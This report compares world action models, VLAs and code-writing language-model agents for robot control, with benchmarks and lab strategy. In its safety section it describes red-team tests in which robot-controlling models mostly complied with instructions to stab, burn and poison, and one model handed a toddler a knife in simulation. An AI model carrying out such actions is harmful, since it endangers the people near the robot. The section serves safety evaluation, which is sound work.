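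Praxis-1, which Runway released with open weights in November 2026, has 27 billion parameters. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) reports a success rate of 46.2% over 1,200 attempts on RoboLab-120, an Nvidia benchmark, compared with 28.0% for π0.5. Chance can't explain an 18-point gap over that many attempts, though it might explain Praxis-1's lead over the next world action model, FLUX 3 Action, which scored 42.9%. *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics* (O’Shei, 2026) describes a warehouse test with Noble Machines, one of Runway's partners. After 30 minutes of examples, a robot running Praxis-1 cleared a disordered pile of planks six times out of ten.

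| Test | Who reported it | Attempts per policy | Best VLA listed | World action model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 unfamiliar tasks, AgiBot G1 | Nvidia | 80 | 16.3% progress | DreamZero, 39.5% progress |
| 20 unfamiliar tasks, Franka arm | Nvidia | 40 | GR00T N1.6, 12.5% | DreamZero, 22.5% |
| 10 kinds of task, ALOHA arms | Robotera and universities | Not given in the text | π0.5, 40.0% | VPP2, 58.5% |
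| RoboDojo, 42 simulated tasks | Robotera and universities | Not given in the text | Xiaomi-Robotics-1, 13.9% | VPP2, 32.3% |
| RoboLab-120 | Runway | 1,200 | π0.5, 28.0% | Praxis-1, 46.2% |

World action models lead in every row, but each row comes from a developer of the winning system. On RoboDojo, Xiaomi's VLA, which learned from more than 100,000 hours of real-world recordings, scored higher than every world action model in the comparison except VPP2. VPP2 scored only 4.1% in the category for unfamiliar tasks. General-purpose language models do much better on those tasks, and one has since passed VPP2's overall score.

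### The cost of generating video

A robot can't wait long for its next movement. In its simplest form, DreamZero took 5.7 seconds on one graphics card to produce a 1.6-second chunk of movement, so the robot would have stood still most of the time. Ye and colleagues cut this to 0.15 seconds, or about seven chunks per second, using two of Nvidia's GB200 data-centre processors. The gain came partly from letting the robot carry out one chunk while the network prepared the next, and partly from splitting the work between two processors and reusing earlier calculations. They say current VLAs produce more than 20 chunks per second on consumer graphics cards.

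This difference matters most when something goes wrong. A cup that slips out of a gripper falls about 11 cm in 0.15 seconds and just over 1 cm in 0.05 seconds. The arm would probably not catch it in either case, but a faster policy could tighten its grip sooner after the cup starts to slide.

Newer systems have narrowed the speed gap. VPP2 needs about 0.22 seconds for a two-second chunk, and Yi reports 0.124 seconds for a fast version of GR00T 2. Speed therefore no longer rules out using world action models to control robots, although the hardware may still be too expensive or use too much power for many robots.

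Ye and colleagues found that generating only the actions, without the video frames, would have saved little time, because most of the delay came from the size of the network and the number of denoising steps. They more than halved the remaining delay by cutting the steps from four to one. This change alone reduced progress at clearing tables from 83% to 52%. When they also trained the network to produce clean actions from video that was still mostly noise, progress recovered to 74%, so the robot could evidently act quite well without a clear picture of the future.

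### What robot benchmarks fail to measure

A high score on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks, can be misleading. π0.5 succeeds at 96.9% of the standard tasks but only 11.0% on LIBERO-Pro, which moves the objects or changes the instruction. If the cup is always on the left in training, a policy can score well by moving left without looking for the cup.

World action models have the same weakness. LIBERO-OOD combines familiar objects, layouts and goals into new tasks, and three world action models that score about 98% on standard LIBERO score between 6% and 11% on it. The VLA π0.5 scores 26.8%. VPP2 scores 63.9% on LIBERO-OOD and 45.0% on LIBERO-Pro, so video-based policies can generalize well. However, most of those in Guo and colleagues' comparison generalized worse than a good VLA.

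Results from different tests are also hard to combine. π0.5 scores 97% on LIBERO and 7% on RoboDojo, so a new system's score means little unless the same people tested a baseline under the same conditions. Some developers report completed tasks, while others report partial progress. Developers also decide how to fine-tune their rivals' models and have little reason to spend as long on them as on their own. Liang and colleagues add that one can't tell from success alone whether a policy predicted the right consequence, exploited a regularity in the benchmark or relied on a good low-level controller.

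Runway proposes testing policies inside a learned world model, and reports a correlation of 0.95 between results in the model and real-world results. Large tests would be much cheaper this way. But if a company tests a world action model inside a simulator that learned from the same video, both may make the same mistakes, and the test would miss them.

### Prediction or pretraining?

"Video pretraining" and "predicting the future" overlap, because a video generator learns by predicting video. Training on footage, learning to predict it, and generating a prediction while acting are three different things.

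The evidence for the third is weakest. DreamZero needed only a very noisy prediction, and the Fast-WAM and iWAM experiments gave conflicting results on whether generating a prediction helps. Fast-WAM's poor result on the ALOHA arms is consistent with iWAM's finding that generating a prediction helps in unfamiliar settings. But VPP2 had also trained on far more captioned video, which could explain its lead equally well.

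Ye and colleagues take the close match between DreamZero's videos and its movements as a sign that the video guides the actions. But a single network produces both, so they might match because one error in interpreting the scene affects both. Researchers could test this by changing the predicted video partway through, for example so that the gripper goes to a different cup, and checking whether the arm follows. Kenneth Li and colleagues ran an equivalent test on their Othello network.

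The benefit of learning to predict during training is better supported. Fast-WAM got much worse without video prediction in its training on robot data, so its pretrained video backbone does not account for all of its performance. Guo and colleagues cite several VLAs that also learn to predict, including UP-VLA, which combines understanding images with predicting future ones. If such VLAs could match world action models of the same size, the choice of backbone would matter less than the training objective. AtomVLA, which was trained further with the help of a predictive latent model, scored only 6.3% on LIBERO-Pro, but it differs from π0.5 and VPP2 in too many other ways for this result to settle the question.

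A fair test would need six policies of equal size, trained on the same robot recordings:

| Starting network | Learns actions only | Also predicts video in training | Also predicts video when acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model | Ye and colleagues' VLAs | Missing | Missing |
| Video generator | Fast-WAM with prediction removed | Fast-WAM | DreamZero |

The entries come from separate experiments with different robots and data, so they aren't directly comparable. The comparison between Ye and colleagues' VLAs and DreamZero changes both the starting network and the use of prediction, so it can't show which change helped. To separate the effect of seeing footage from the effect of predicting it, researchers should also train the vision-language model on the video generator's clips, but by having it describe them in words.

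Reliably detecting a difference between 40% and 50% success would take about 390 attempts per policy, nearly five times as many as in DreamZero's largest test. At three minutes per attempt, testing six policies would take roughly 120 hours of robot time. Laboratories that record robots for thousands of hours could easily spare that time, though it would be better if someone with no policy in the comparison ran the test. If the vision-language model that learned to predict video did as well as the video generator, developers could keep the stronger language skills of a VLA and add prediction to its training.

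## Language-model agents that control robots by writing code

The policies compared so far turn camera images into motor commands inside one trained network. A *robot-programming agent* works more like the agent that repaired the online shop. It writes a program for the robot, runs it, reads what went wrong and changes the code. It needs no demonstrations of the task, and it can work without a learned model that predicts the effects of the robot's actions. The recent success of such agents is therefore the most direct challenge to the claim that robots need learned world models. The strength of that challenge depends heavily on what the rest of the system does.

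### From a camera image to a working program

Suppose a robot has to move a cup from behind a teapot to a dish rack. The agent receives the instruction, images from the robot's cameras and a list of routines it can call. Its first program might look like this:

```
cup = find("cup")
grasp = best_grasp(cup)
path = plan_path(to=grasp, avoid=find("teapot"))
follow(path)
close_gripper()
follow(plan_path(to=find("dish rack")))
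open_gripper()
```

Most of the robotics in these seven lines is handled by functions that other people had already written. `find` runs a vision network that locates an object in three dimensions, and `best_grasp` scores possible positions for the gripper. `plan_path` searches for a series of joint angles that moves the arm to the cup without touching the teapot, using *inverse kinematics*, the calculation of which joint angles put the gripper at a given point.

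The agent then tests the program in a physics engine. In the simulation, the gripper holds the cup by its rim, the cup's base swings forward, and the cup catches on the edge of the rack. The log records the collision, so the agent changes the program to grip the cup lower down and approach the rack from above. It then repeats the test with the cup in slightly different places. Once most of these runs succeed, the real robot runs the program, and new camera images show whether the cup is in the rack.

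Nvidia's open-source system ASPIRE keeps a record that its agent uses to diagnose failures. ifeng's *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026) reports that the record includes the objects the vision routine found, the possible grasps, the planned path and any collisions. The agent works back through it to check whether the robot identified the right object, whether the grasp was off target, whether the arm could reach and whether the planner had found a usable path. It adds successful fixes to a library of skills for later tasks.

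*GaP* (Graph-as-Policy; Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) arranges the program as a graph. Each node is a module, such as a grasp planner, and the links carry results from one module to the next. Its agents have a library of more than 50 skills and rehearse different graphs in parallel. If grasping fails, they can replace or adjust that module and leave the rest alone, whereas fixing a fault in a VLA usually requires more training. The system is meant for jobs such as packing groceries, where the robot and its surroundings stay the same but the objects vary.

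Much of the recent progress has come from models getting better at revising their code. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested successive models from Anthropic and other companies on simple control problems, such as balancing a pendulum. On tasks with a clear end point, most models did about equally well on the first try, but the newer ones improved much more on later tries.

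Agents also do worse without a record of their attempts. Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a test in which an agent put blocks into a box in all four layouts, but in only two when it had no history of its earlier actions. In both failures, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same unsuccessful attempt to place it. Without feedback on how far each movement missed its target, the agent's average number of decisions per task rose from 16.7 to 35.6.

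### Whose skill the programs contain

Google's SayCan, from April 2022, used a language model only to plan. It could divide the job of cleaning up a spill into steps such as fetching a rag, but other software had to carry out each step (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). Later that year, *Code as Policies*, by Jacky Liang and colleagues, had the language model write a program that called perception and movement routines. The program could also contain loops and do arithmetic with the objects' positions. VoxPoser used a language model to build three-dimensional maps for a motion planner. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) reports that VoxPoser had a success rate of 70% to 90% on real tasks but needed a custom description of the scene and prompts written for each environment.

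It is hard to tell how much of this success came from the language model. If a robotics engineer has already written a routine called `put_cup_in_rack`, an agent can complete the task with one line of code. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of earlier systems and introduces a benchmark to separate the agent's ability from the help its designers supplied. According to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks*, none of the twelve leading models tested matched the reliability of human-written programs in a single attempt, and even the best failed without building blocks designed by people. Extra computation during the task closed much of the gap. CaP-Agent0, an agent that used this approach, matched or beat the human-written programs on four of seven tasks.

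Berman and colleagues also found that performance depended on how the model was connected to the robot. When models had to specify each small movement of a simulated arm, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. They did far better when they supervised a VLA that produced the movements.

Those tests date from July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, and their figures for direct control are out of date. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts. Astra chose the gripper's positions, and an inverse kinematics routine set the joints. In another demonstration, a researcher recorded a person doing a new task and gave the video to Astra, which got a robot arm to do the same task on the first try. In these cases the model chose movements one after another, so it didn't use a physics engine for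 planning.

*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) found that ready-made movements could hinder an agent. On a two-armed robot, Astra succeeded in 90% of attempts at a difficult object-selection test when it controlled the movements from camera images, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it had to choose from a list of ready-made movements described in text, it succeeded in only 25% of attempts at an easier test. Human-designed routines help if they include the movements a task requires, but a fixed list can leave out an adjustment the agent needs.

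### Tests on arms, a humanoid and a robot dog

ASPIRE's success rate rose sharply when Nvidia replaced its language model with GPT-6 Astra, reaching 99% on the 80 tasks of LIBERO-Pro, a benchmark where objects are moved or instructions changed. π0.5 scored 11.0% and VPP2 45.0%. The gap is too large to dismiss, but ASPIRE had an advantage because its agent can find out why a program failed and rewrite it, while a VLA normally has to act with what it learned in training.

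*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) cites Nvidia's *Astranomy* as further evidence that GPT-6 Astra can beat the best VLAs at manipulation. According to Williams, Astra was briefly the top-rated system on RoboDojo, ahead of π0.5. On RoboColiseum, a set of simulated tests, four general-purpose models scored far above specialized robot policies at following instructions and understanding space. But all four did worse than a specialized policy called Paimon at general manipulation, which included opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves.

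The most varied test, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), uses a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. This design measures something close to programming skill, because the model's weights don't change and everything it learned has to be in its files.

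GPT-6.2 Astra led with 71.0 out of 100, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5. It succeeded completely in 61 of its 100 episodes, and partial credit made up the rest of its score. It was perfect at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. However, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes across all the models, far fewer than the ten-year-old in LeCun's dishwasher example would manage, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

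Tests on real robots also show how much work remains. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many benchmarks into ratings, where the odds that one system outscores another are

odds = 10^(difference in rating / 400).

GPT-6.2 Astra's rating of 2,051 is about 800 points above that of π0, the best system in October 2024, which implies odds of about 100 to 1 in Astra's favor. Two language models now rank above every specialized robot model. Yet on the hardest tasks of one real-robot benchmark, the best language model succeeds in only one in ten attempts. Each attempt takes about 3 minutes and costs about $11. Counting the failed attempts, each finished task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115.

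Playground, which sells robot evaluations, calculates that the leader's odds against π0 have doubled every five weeks since September. If that continued for a year, the leader would finish nine in ten of these tasks. Three months is a short basis for a one-year projection, especially since two models released eight days apart account for most of the rise.

Anthropic's Project Fetch mainly tests whether language models can write software for a robot, though it is often cited as evidence that they can operate one. In August 2025, two teams of Anthropic employees without robotics experience programmed a robot dog, one team with Claude's help and the other without. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) later gave the job to Claude Opus 4.7 alone, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. On the four tasks that both teams had completed,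 such as connecting to the dog's camera, the team without Claude took 361 minutes, the team with Claude took 181, and Opus 4.7 took less than 10.

The dog's built-in software handled walking, so Opus 4.7 did not have to control the legs. It still failed to fetch a beach ball, the task the project was named after. It could get the dog behind the ball and knock it towards the start, but not with enough control to bring it back. The employees had also failed to write a program that fetched the ball, although some could nudge it back by remote control. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote one that worked, so the task can be done without a learned world model, but it requires detecting that the ball has drifted, working out how the last nudge caused this, and adjusting the next one.

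### A simulator made from a short video

Rehearsal in a physics engine requires someone to build the scene, which can take more work than writing the robot's program. Agents have begun to build scenes too. According to Huxiu, one researcher gave Astra camera recordings and movement data from a real robot. Astra calibrated the cameras, rebuilt the scene in the physics engine MuJoCo and estimated the physical properties, so the recorded movements could be replayed in simulation.

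Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, who also worked on Graph-as-Policy, tried something similar with less information. Lorica (2026) reports in *I changed my mind about world models* that Goldberg's group gave a leading model a physics engine and a brief recording of a robot wiping ink off a metal bar with a sponge. The model built a simulation of the scene, and agents improved the wiping program there before running it on the real robot.

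In one trial, the robot pushed the bar over, because the video had not allowed a reliable estimate of the bar's mass. It is easy to see why. A sideways push F at the top of an upright bar of height h, width w and mass m tips it over if

F × h > m × g × w / 2,

where g is the strength of gravity, provided that the bar doesn't slide first. Suppose the bar is 10 cm tall and 4 cm wide. If it is solid steel, it weighs about 1.26 kg, and tipping it takes about 2.5 newtons. If it is aluminium, it weighs about 0.43 kg, and 0.85 newtons is enough. A wiping program that pushes with 2 newtons is safe for the steel bar and knocks over the aluminium one. A video of a bar that stays upright throughout is consistent with either metal.

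This is a clear case of the sim-to-real gap, but it is weaker evidence for learned world models than it seems. A model trained on video would have the same information about this bar as the agent. It might have learned that metal objects are usually heavy, but a language model can learn that from text. The better remedy is to have the robot push the bar gently, using a force sensor to narrow down its mass, so the agent can update the simulator with the new estimate. A learned model that updates during use could also benefit from the same push.

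A commercial trial by Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting robots, suggests how agents might improve machines already in use. Lorica reports that agents analysed 500 events from the company's robots and developed three possible fixes in about ten hours. Ambi then tried all three on robots in customers' warehouses for ten days. Two lowered the number of packages handled, while the third raised it by 4.2 packages an hour. Ambi says it installed that third fix on 30% of its American fleet.

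One successful fix out of three is quite useful if fixes are quick to write, but it is a modest scientific result. If none of the three had made any difference, random variation would still make at least one appear to help seven times out of eight. A follow-up trial of the successful fix would show how much of the gain is real. Writing the fixes took ten hours and testing them took ten days, which reverses the usual proportions of engineering work. The agent could run 212 tests almost at once for the delivery bug, but the only reliable way to test these fixes was to use them in real warehouses and measure the effects, and two of them did harm.

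### Which parts of the system make predictions

Lorica concludes that learned world models are not always necessary for bounded industrial jobs, and that companies developing them should show what they add. That is reasonable, but "no learned world model" doesn't mean "no model". Several parts of a robot-programming system predict something, and people wrote some of them by hand:

| Question | What answers it | Did it learn the answer from data? |
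|---|---|---|
| Where will the gripper be if the elbow bends by 10 degrees? | Equations describing the arm | No |
| Will the arm hit the teapot on this path? | Motion planner using the shapes of both | No, though a trained network may have located the teapot |
| Will the cup slip or tip if the gripper pulls here? | Physics engine | The equations no, the cup's weight and friction perhaps |
| Should the robot move the teapot first? | Language model | Yes, implicitly |
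| How should a walking robot move its legs? | Often a trained walking policy | Yes, though this is a policy and may predict nothing |

The physics engine is an explicit world model, and an agent that tries ten grasps in it and keeps the best is doing the kind of search LeCun recommends. Graph-as-Policy therefore supports his view that planning needs a model. But it counts against his view of how to build one, because it uses the kind of detailed simulator he advises against, not a trained latent predictor.

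When Astra controlled the arm directly to put the block into the bowl, it had equations for the arm but no simulator to show what would happen to the block. Any prediction about the block must therefore have come from the language model itself. Richens and colleagues' theorem suggests that an agent that can handle many long tasks would have some such knowledge, but one short task is not enough to show that Astra has it. In a RoboColiseum example, a model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When instructed to hold the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands. The model could carry out the right grip but had not worked out for itself that its first grip would fail.

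These results also don't prove that training on text is enough. GPT-6 Astra also takes in images, and its developers may have trained it for robots. Playground compared 21 language models and found that better programmers usually control robots better, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating is 382 points higher than its programming scores would predict, which multiplies its odds by about nine. Playground believes that laboratories are now fine-tuning their models for robots, although its data can't confirm this. If so, Astra's lead would support Dubois's view that developers can extend language models step by step, but would reveal little about what a model can learn from text alone. Anthropic, by contrast, says that Opus 4.7's progress on Project Fetch came from general improvements rather than a concerted effort on robotics.

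The wiping robot and the sorting robots show that robots can do some useful tasks without a learned world model. They don't show that such a model would be useless, or that the same method would work in an unfamiliar kitchen. A household robot might need a new simulation every time somebody leaves a strange object on the worktop, whereas a warehouse robot can use the same one for years.

### The delay of remote models

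The largest language models run in data centres and are slow. Huxiu's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) reports that Astra took 18.56 seconds to make a single decision, and that putting a pen into a holder took four hours and cost $55. A loading station at BMW has to finish its work every 37 seconds, and two of Astra's decisions would take slightly longer than that, not counting the time the robot needs to move.

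Legged robots need commands even more frequently. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling one in real time requires about 83 commands a second, while models that answer without first reasoning produce one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. Berman and colleagues paused the simulator between decisions so that the delay wouldn't ruin every test. Huxiu reports that when someone connected Astra to a four-legged robot that needed 50 commands a second, the attempt lasted five seconds.

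Writing a program avoids most of the delay, because the program runs on the robot's own computer. Suppose packing an item takes 15 decisions. If Astra made each decision remotely, the item would take more than four and a half minutes. If Astra had instead written a program that packs an item in 12 seconds and needs help with one item in 20, the average would be about 13 seconds per item. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra is too large to run on a robot, so a robot would still need a small local model for times when the internet connection fails. A program partly answers this objection, because it would keep working without a connection.

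Shen also objects that Astra doesn't react quickly enough to sudden changes. This objection is harder to answer, because a program can respond quickly only to changes its author expected. The code can tighten the grip when a cup starts to slip, but only if the agent planned for that. If a cat jumps onto the table, the robot may have to stop and wait 18 seconds for new instructions. A trained policy, or a fast learned world model with a planner, could choose a new movement immediately, although it too might do badly if its training didn't include similar events.

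### Close fits, cloth and the case for learned skills

Of Astra's two simplest tests, it did well only on the one that needed little precision. It put the block into the bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. A block can land almost anywhere in a bowl, while a puzzle piece a few millimetres off centre catches on the edge. People solve this by feel, sliding the piece around until it drops in. An agent that looks at a photograph, waits and moves the gripper again gets very little information from touch.

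Cloth is harder to describe than a rigid object. Six numbers give a rigid cup's position and tilt, but a crumpled shirt can have any number of folds, many of them hidden. Hand-written physics can still simulate cloth to some extent, since the laundry that every model failed to handle in the humanoid test was part of a simulation. Those failures therefore don't show that cloth requires a learned world model. They may have more to do with finding an edge of the cloth, keeping hold of it and getting all of it through a small door.

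Ye and colleagues found that VLAs and world action models can both learn to fold shirts from enough demonstrations. This is a good argument for using learned policies in such tasks, but it doesn't show that the robot needs a learned model of cloth. A robot-programming agent could call a trained folding policy as one of its routines and write code for the rest of the job. Lorica likewise expects that a VLA may remain the best choice for some difficult skills.

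How well the two would work together is still uncertain. Huxiu reports that when Astra reviewed a VLA's proposed actions, the success rate rose from 5.83% to 25.83%, with no new demonstrations or training. Berman and colleagues found that a VLA supervised by a language model did worse overall than the same VLA without a supervisor, although the best supervisors came close and helped on tasks the VLA couldn't do alone. Both findings make sense if a supervisor prevents many mistakes by a weak policy but sometimes interrupts a strong one that would have succeeded.

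### Safety around people

One clear safety advantage of a program over a trained network is that an engineer can read it, test it and forbid changes to it. The advantage shrinks if the agent rewrites the program after every failure, because a factory that had approved one version for work beside people would have to check each new one.

Language models are a weak safeguard against dangerous instructions. Popular AI's *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (2026) describes RoboHarm, a test in which researchers repeatedly gave five such instructions to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and a specialized robot model, MolmoAct2, while the models controlled real robot arms. The models explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. If the trials were spread evenly across models and tasks, that model refused the task every time, and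 the other 280 trials produced only two refusals.

Models that behave well in conversation don't reliably behave well when controlling a robot. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first through written descriptions and then in control of a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful and harmless in the written tests, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. One of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers chose situations likely to expose such failures, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower. A physics engine would have done little to prevent the knife failure, because it can predict the knife's path without representing that the person receiving it is two years old.

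Safeguards are therefore more dependable when they are outside the language model. Engineers can limit the arm's speed and force in a controller that the agent isn't permitted to change, and stop the motors when a sensor detects a person nearby. The same safeguards work for robots controlled by VLAs and world action models, whose errors are harder to find by reading than errors in code. They can't prevent every accident, because a robot can cause harm even when it moves slowly and gently, for example by handing someone a knife.

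### Records from robots at work

A language model gives no company much of an advantage in robotics if its competitors can pay for the same one. The Ambi trial also depended on 500 recorded events from working robots and on warehouses in which to test the results, neither of which a competitor could buy with the model. Textbooks are unlikely to cover whether a box sticks to a suction cup on a humid day, and internet video may not show it either, because video doesn't record the suction.

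Even a very capable robot-programming agent may depend on data from the place where its robot works. It can make good use of a small amount of this data, because it can read the record of a single failure and change the relevant line of code. A learned world model usually needs many more examples, but it might find patterns that nobody would think to write into a program, such as a slight change in vibration before a box falls.

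Ambi's three fixes could be used to compare the two approaches. Researchers could give the same records to a robot-programming agent with a physics engine and to a learned world model, ask each to predict how every proposed fix would change the number of packages per hour, and check the predictions against the warehouse trials. Each harmful fix that a system identified in advance would save ten days of testing. A learned world model would add value if it identified harmful fixes better than the physics engine did.

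## How laboratories divide compute and people between the routes

In March 2026, OpenAI expected its robotics work to build on its work in video generation, but by November it expected its general-purpose models to control robots directly. Google DeepMind pursued both routes throughout this period. Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li each raised about a billion dollars for companies devoted to world models.

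### Why OpenAI closed Sora

The first version of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, appeared in early 2024. In September 2025, the company released an app that let people insert themselves into short generated videos. The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but by January downloads had fallen 45%. In March 2026, OpenAI told employees that it would shut down the app, the website and outside developers' access to the model. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* reports that Sora was using a significant amount of compute. The closure ended an agreement under which Disney would have licensed more than 200 characters and invested $1 billion in OpenAI.

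OpenAI was giving up a video product but kept the research team. A spokesperson told Axios that the team would continue with "world simulation research to advance robotics", so OpenAI was still pursuing learned world models as a route to robots.

Greg Brockman told the journalist Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that OpenAI's two priorities were a personal assistant and an AI that could solve hard problems, and that it did not have enough compute even for those. He called Sora "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT series, because OpenAI builds the two kinds of model in very different ways. He said that pursuing both branches was very hard to sustain while compute was short.

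He gives image generation as an example. OpenAI kept the image generator in ChatGPT because it uses the GPT architecture, so better training methods for GPT models can improve images, speech and code together. Much of the work on Sora would have improved only Sora. OpenAI based the decision on whether a product needed its own line of models, not on whether it produced text or images.

Brockman described the choice as a matter of "sequencing and timing". When Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on text models, he answered "absolutely, yes". But he also said that OpenAI had definitively answered the question of how far text models can go, and that these models would reach general AI. These positions seem slightly at odds, because if text models were certain to reach general AI, it isn't obvious why robotics needed separate research on video.

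### The robotics team that OpenAI built and dispersed

OpenAI was spending heavily on robots when it closed Sora. That same month, it leased a 202,000-square-foot warehouse in Richmond, California, according to 钛媒体's *OpenAI 曾说只做大脑，如今招了 27 个制造身体的员工*. The building's electricity supply exceeds 14,000 amps, more than three times what a well-supplied industrial warehouse normally has. In San Francisco, contractors had been remotely controlling robot arms since February 2025 to record demonstrations such as putting bread in a toaster.

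Two accounts describe a serious effort but disagree on the number of contractors. 钛媒体 reports that the operation started with about 100 and grew more than fourfold, which implies more than 400. 凤凰网科技's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026) says that the laboratory had about 100 data collectors, working in three shifts, after it had expanded more than fourfold.

In October, OpenAI was advertising 27 robotics jobs with base salaries from $177,000 to $500,000. Four were for specialists in actuators, the motors and gears that move a robot's joints. Guy Hoffman, an engineering professor at Cornell University, read all 27 advertisements and concluded that OpenAI was assembling a team to design its own robots. None of the advertisements mentioned a production target. 钛媒体 suspects that OpenAI wants the robots mainly to collect training data. This is plausible, but it is a guess.

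Three weeks later, the team was no longer a separate unit. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that the researchers joined the main research organisation under Mark Chen, the chief research officer, while the applied robotics and hardware staff joined the Applied organisation under Brockman. OpenAI's booth at a robotics conference in Austin that week was empty. According to *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (宋, 2026), the team was disbanded 166 days after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced OpenAI Robotics. OpenAI had started rebuilding a robotics team in 2024.

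OpenAI gave Shao a technical reason. Its researchers had assumed at the start of the year that models such as Sora were the best way forward, because generating realistic video requires some implicit knowledge of how the physical world works. GPT-6 Astra and other general-purpose models then proved able to control robots directly. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took the reorganisation as a sign that OpenAI considers robotics "no longer a special problem".

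The results available by November make this explanation believable. Nvidia found that an agent using Astra succeeded at 74.8% of a set of simulated manipulation tasks, compared with 51.0% for specialised robot models (O’Shei, 2026, *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*). O’Shei doubts that such scores will hold up in factories. Russ Tedrake of MIT points out that robot companies collect data there that general datasets can't supply.

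OpenAI presents the change as a way to speed up robotics. *OpenAI组织调整，解散机器人团队* (钟, 2026) reports that OpenAI engineer David Schnurr said robotics research was continuing and 15 positions were open. That is less than 2% of the more than 800 jobs OpenAI was advertising and fewer than the 27 from October, although OpenAI may have filled some of those, and the two counts may not cover the same jobs. Altman still wants to show a humanoid robot publicly in 2027.

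The merger may also be a retreat. OpenAI wound down its first robotics team in 2020, and its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba later cited the shortage of robot data and a more efficient path to general AI as reasons. Companies often merge teams to save money. OpenAI reportedly had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the latest quarter, and it is preparing for a possible stock-market listing in early 2027. But it had a better technical argument in 2026 than in 2020, because its language models could control a robot arm by then.

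### Companies that keep both routes

Google DeepMind has kept both branches that OpenAI found hard to sustain together. In October it released Genie 4, which works with a Gemini language model, and 宋 reports that it has also released Gemini Robotics 2, which extends its robot models to whole-body control. Demis Hassabis expects that general AI will need further breakthroughs. Anyone who shares that view but doesn't know where the breakthroughs will come from has good reason to fund more than one line of research, and to connect the lines where they help each other.

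Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company, also has an immediate use for world models in the driving simulator of Waymo, its robotaxi company. The only such user of Sora within OpenAI was a robotics programme that had no product to sell.

Nvidia supports nearly every approach. It develops the Cosmos world models and the GR00T robot policies, and has invested in LeCun's company. *AMD acquires Fei-Fei Li’s physical AI startup World Labs for $8.2 billion* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that it also works with the self-driving company Wayve. Its robot-programming system ASPIRE uses GPT-6 Astra. Nvidia sells the chips that all these systems need, so it profits whichever route succeeds, and profits more if developers pursue several at once. Its investments in world models are therefore weak evidence that it expects them to beat language models.

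### LeCun's departure and the sale of World Labs

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 over its focus on language models, and co-founded AMI Labs in Paris the next month. In March 2026 the company announced $1.03 billion in seed funding from backers including Bezos Expeditions, Nvidia and Samsung. It expects to take about five years to develop a product it can sell. If it spread the money evenly over that period, it would have about $206 million a year.

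AMI Labs says little about how it will use the money. Mike Rabbat, its vice president for world models, said only that the company would discuss its plans when it was ready, according to Begeek's *World models : le grand flou sur le business* (2026). He later added that it was still in a research and construction phase. Alex de Vigan, who runs the data supplier Physicl, knows that world-model companies find his data useful but doesn't know how they use it. He would like to know so that he could build better datasets for them.

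Meta's division of effort since LeCun left is harder to describe. The company worked on world models for years and developed V-JEPA 2. It has also agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of GPUs from the chipmaker AMD, but these can train either kind of model.

Li's company, World Labs, had raised roughly $1 billion when AMD agreed in September 2026 to buy it for $8.2 billion in shares. AMD announced on 16 November that the sale had closed, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (2026). Li is now AMD's chief scientist and reports to its chief executive, Lisa Su. Oreskovic quotes Li as explaining that AI without "a focused hardware effort" is inefficient, hard to scale and, for her purposes, "trapped in the digital world".

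Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026) reports that World Labs' researchers will continue their work on foundational models and also help AMD's engineers plan future hardware and software. The researchers have probably gained easier access to chips, but AMD has other priorities, including competing with Nvidia and supplying large customers that work on language models. One of these, OpenAI, expects to start using AMD's new Helios systems in the last quarter of 2026, according to AMD's *AAI 2026*.

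AMD paid World Labs' shareholders $8.2 billion in stock. None of that is a research budget, so the price doesn't show how much AMD will spend on world models.

### Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese groups

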